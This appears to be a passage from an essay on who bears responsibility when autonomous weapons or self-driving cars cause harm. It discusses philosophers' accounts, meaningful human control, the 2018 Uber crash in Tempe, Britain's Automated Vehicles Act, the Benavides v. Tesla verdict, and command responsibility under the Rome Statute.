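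Both philosophers nevertheless describe a narrower problem that does affect semi-autonomous systems. Matthias thinks responsibility shrinks with control. He would not blame a technician on Earth for steering a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm when signals take 20 minutes to arrive, even though the rover never learned anything. He also thinks a person cannot supervise a machine that works too fast for them or has better information. Sparrow asks whether a fighter pilot is responsible for shooting down the wrong aircraft when software had marked it as hostile.

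In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had wrongly classified. The crew's decision to fire does not make them fully responsible, because they had little to go on except that classification. The people who had trained the crew and equipped the battery also bear some responsibility.

### Deploying, sharing and signing

One answer is that commanders are responsible for whatever they deploy. Sparrow objects that this treats a "smart" weapon like a dumb one and may punish officers for choices they did not control. His objection applies strongly to the aircraft he imagines, which commits a war crime for reasons of its own. It is much weaker for a Harpy, because the commander sets the search area and target criteria, which largely determine what the munition can hit by mistake. A commander can still have a good excuse, such as misleading test results from the manufacturer.

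Other writers divide the responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, uses the military chain of command to divide it. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces harm back to everyone who took part in delegating the task, including the user on the ground and the people who designed and approved the system, even though they later lost control. Whether they also deserve blame depends on whether they were negligent and whether the purpose justified the risk.

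In one of Porter's examples, a self-driving car takes a few seconds to detect a child in broken sunlight, then gives its passenger too little time to take over, and hits the child. Porter's account connects the harm to both the passenger and the car's developers. The developers' decision to rely on such a short warning seems far more open to blame than the passenger's decision to ride to the supermarket.

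Sharing responsibility need not leave each person with very little, as is commonly feared, because moral blame does not have to add up to 100 per cent. If an engineer hides a fault and a commander ignores separate signs of it, the bad behaviour of one does not reduce the blame the other deserves.

Champagne and Tonkens propose that a senior figure, such as a general or president, accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. They call this a "blank check". A ship's captain already accepts similar responsibility for the crew's conduct as a condition of the post. They argue that nobody should deploy the weapons unless someone accepts this responsibility.

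Champagne and Tonkens' proposal guarantees that someone will answer for a strike, but it doesn't show that the person is guilty. Someone who volunteers to serve a murderer's sentence does not become guilty of the murder. Champagne and Tonkens reply that responsibility need not depend on having caused the harm. Even if they are right, their proposal requires informed and unforced consent. A president can give that, but a junior soldier ordered to sit at a console probably can't.

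### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful human control* is the demand that people continue to understand and influence a system enough to answer for what it does. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give it two necessary conditions, which they adapt from a theory of free will. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

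**Tracking** requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The test is how the system would respond in different circumstances, such as whether it would detect children at the target and stop the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It classified the usual photographs correctly but would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A record of correct answers therefore doesn't prove that a system is tracking the right thing.

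Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who both understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly blame them for its effects. If the programmers know the software's limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software, there is a responsibility gap because no one meets both conditions.

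On this account, a person can have control without approving every attack, and approving an attack is not enough to give them control. In this respect it is close to the standard in the Geneva talks, which relies heavily on limits that people set beforehand. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is culpable for that reason.

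Suppose a munition's software labels a vehicle as a tank, shows its operator a blurred image, and attacks unless the operator objects within five seconds. Drivers in take-over experiments needed almost three seconds on average to begin responding. The table shows how both conditions apply to this design and two variations.

| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The operator trusts the label, and the engineers expect the operator to catch errors | Fails, because a tractor would usually be attacked too | Fails, unless someone else understands the risk and accepts responsibility |
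| A commander has read tests showing that operators miss most errors, and uses the munition anyway | Fails, if sparing civilians is the reason that counts | Met by the commander |
| The munition waits for approval, the video is clear, and the operator has practised on known errors | Much better, because doubt or silence prevents the attack | The operator can meet it |

The middle row is a difficult case because the munition might track the commander's aim very well if that aim was only to attack quickly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and that someone has to set a threshold for how reliably a system must respond. Their conditions help an investigator find what went wrong, but they don't set that threshold.

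They are more definite about what should happen before the five seconds begin. Drunk drivers are responsible for a crash they were too impaired to avoid, because they chose to drink. Operators, too, should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check possible. If the operator had no chance to check, the people who chose the five-second limit are responsible.

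### The nearest person and the Tempe crash

Blame often falls on the person closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents and their press coverage, and argues that people may blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted in The Observer). Her cases include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and The Observer's columnist applied the idea to the safety driver of an Uber test car.

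On the night of 18 March 2018, that car, a converted Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| The next few seconds | It changed its classification several times and failed to predict her path |
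| 1.2 seconds | It recognised the danger, but a built-in delay, meant to prevent false alarms, held back its response for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, took the wheel |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. They had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the Uber system was driving. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and investigators found that the company did too little to counter their complacency.

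Vasquez had been looking down at her phone. Investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least soften the impact. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The criminal case fits Elish's pattern, since only the person in the driver's seat faced charges. Elish's description of a person with limited control fits less well. The alert came far too late to help, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and she could have braked without an alert, so she deserved some blame. Uber, though, had given one person a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, with almost no safeguard if she failed. The prosecution seems unfair mainly because it charged no one else.

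### Britain divides responsibility by time

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for the driving. When an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes a *user-in-charge*. If the car runs a red light, the user-in-charge commits no offence. Regulators instead hold a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, responsible and can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must stay fit to drive.

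If the car needs the person to drive, it issues a *transition demand*. The person must be able to notice the demand and have enough time to take over. The car must drive safely in the meantime and deal safely with a failure to respond. When the transition period ends, the user loses the immunity, even if they haven't touched the wheel. The Act doesn't set the period in seconds, so its length depends largely on what regulators accept for each feature.

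The Act divides responsibility by time rather than by percentage, so at any moment either the user or the company answers for how the car drives. It would not have protected Vasquez, because her car was a prototype that relied on her to watch the road. It also does not protect drivers using level 2 systems, who must watch the road throughout. It creates offences for marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car with a level 2 system can drive itself. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

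An earlier British law, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate people injured by a car that was driving itself, so a victim does not have to prove a software defect first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

### Florida divides it by share

A Florida jury had to divide responsibility for a crash in which the driver was supposed to be watching the road. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo on 25 April 2019 when it hit a parked Chevrolet. The Chevrolet struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly hurt Dillon Angulo. McGee had reached down for his phone and run a stop sign at more than 60 miles per hour. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the sign and the parked car.

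In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, which left 67 per cent for McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news article. The implied total for compensation is:

$43 million / 0.33 ≈ $130 million

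The driver's larger share of the fault reduced the compensatory damages Tesla owes but not the punitive damages. Tesla owes $243 million, or about 74 per cent of the combined $330 million, although the jury found it only a third responsible. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify the punitive award. But a jury could consistently assign a company a minority of the fault and still punish it heavily, because the percentages describe who contributed to the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved.

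The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would cut the punitive award to about $129 million if it is based on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, but would have no effect if it is based on the full $130 million, because the award is already well below three times that amount.

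The appeal was still pending in November 2026. Tesla blames McGee's recklessness and denies that a defect caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side says the jury heard enough evidence to find that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

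The verdict shows that a court can blame an inattentive driver and still examine the design that relied on his attention. But the 33 per cent figure is one jury's judgement about one crash. It doesn't measure how autonomous the car was, and another jury might choose a different figure.

### Command responsibility has no percentages

The law of war has no equivalent procedure for dividing fault between an operator, a commander and a manufacturer. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps within their power to prevent or punish them. A court can convict both the commander and the subordinate, and convicting one does not reduce the other's guilt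 by a percentage.

This rule requires a crime by a subordinate. A munition cannot commit one, because it has no intentions, and an operator who honestly mistakes a tractor for a tank may not have committed one either. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, and courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough. A commander who was merely careless about a weapon's error rate could therefore escape conviction. This gap can appear even when the machine does not learn or have reasons of its own, and it also exists for careless artillery fire.

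Compensation is also harder to obtain than in Florida. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a US appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat, so no jury decided how much fault belonged to the crew, the display or its designers. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

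### Operators, commanders and manufacturers

An operator's blame should depend on what they could realistically have noticed and stopped. Investigators therefore need a record of what the screen showed, how long the operator had to decide, and whether refusing was a real option. An operator has little excuse for ignoring a clear video of civilians, but may have a good one for approving a blurred image in five seconds. That excuse is weaker if they knew the check was worthless and said nothing.

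The commander chooses where the weapon searches, how long it operates and often how much time its supervisor gets, and so bears most of the responsibility when supervision could not have worked. A commander should see results from tests of the operator and the software together, not just of the software. Having the commander sign an acceptance of the risk, as Champagne and Tonkens propose, would make it harder to claim afterwards that the operator was in control.

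Manufacturers know the most about how a system fails but face the least legal risk after a wartime mistake. Governments could partly correct this through contracts that require suppliers to disclose known errors and pay for defects they concealed. Such contracts would not compensate victims directly, but they would give commanders the information they need to understand the systems they deploy. They would also make it much harder for suppliers to leave operators responsible for faults the suppliers already knew about.
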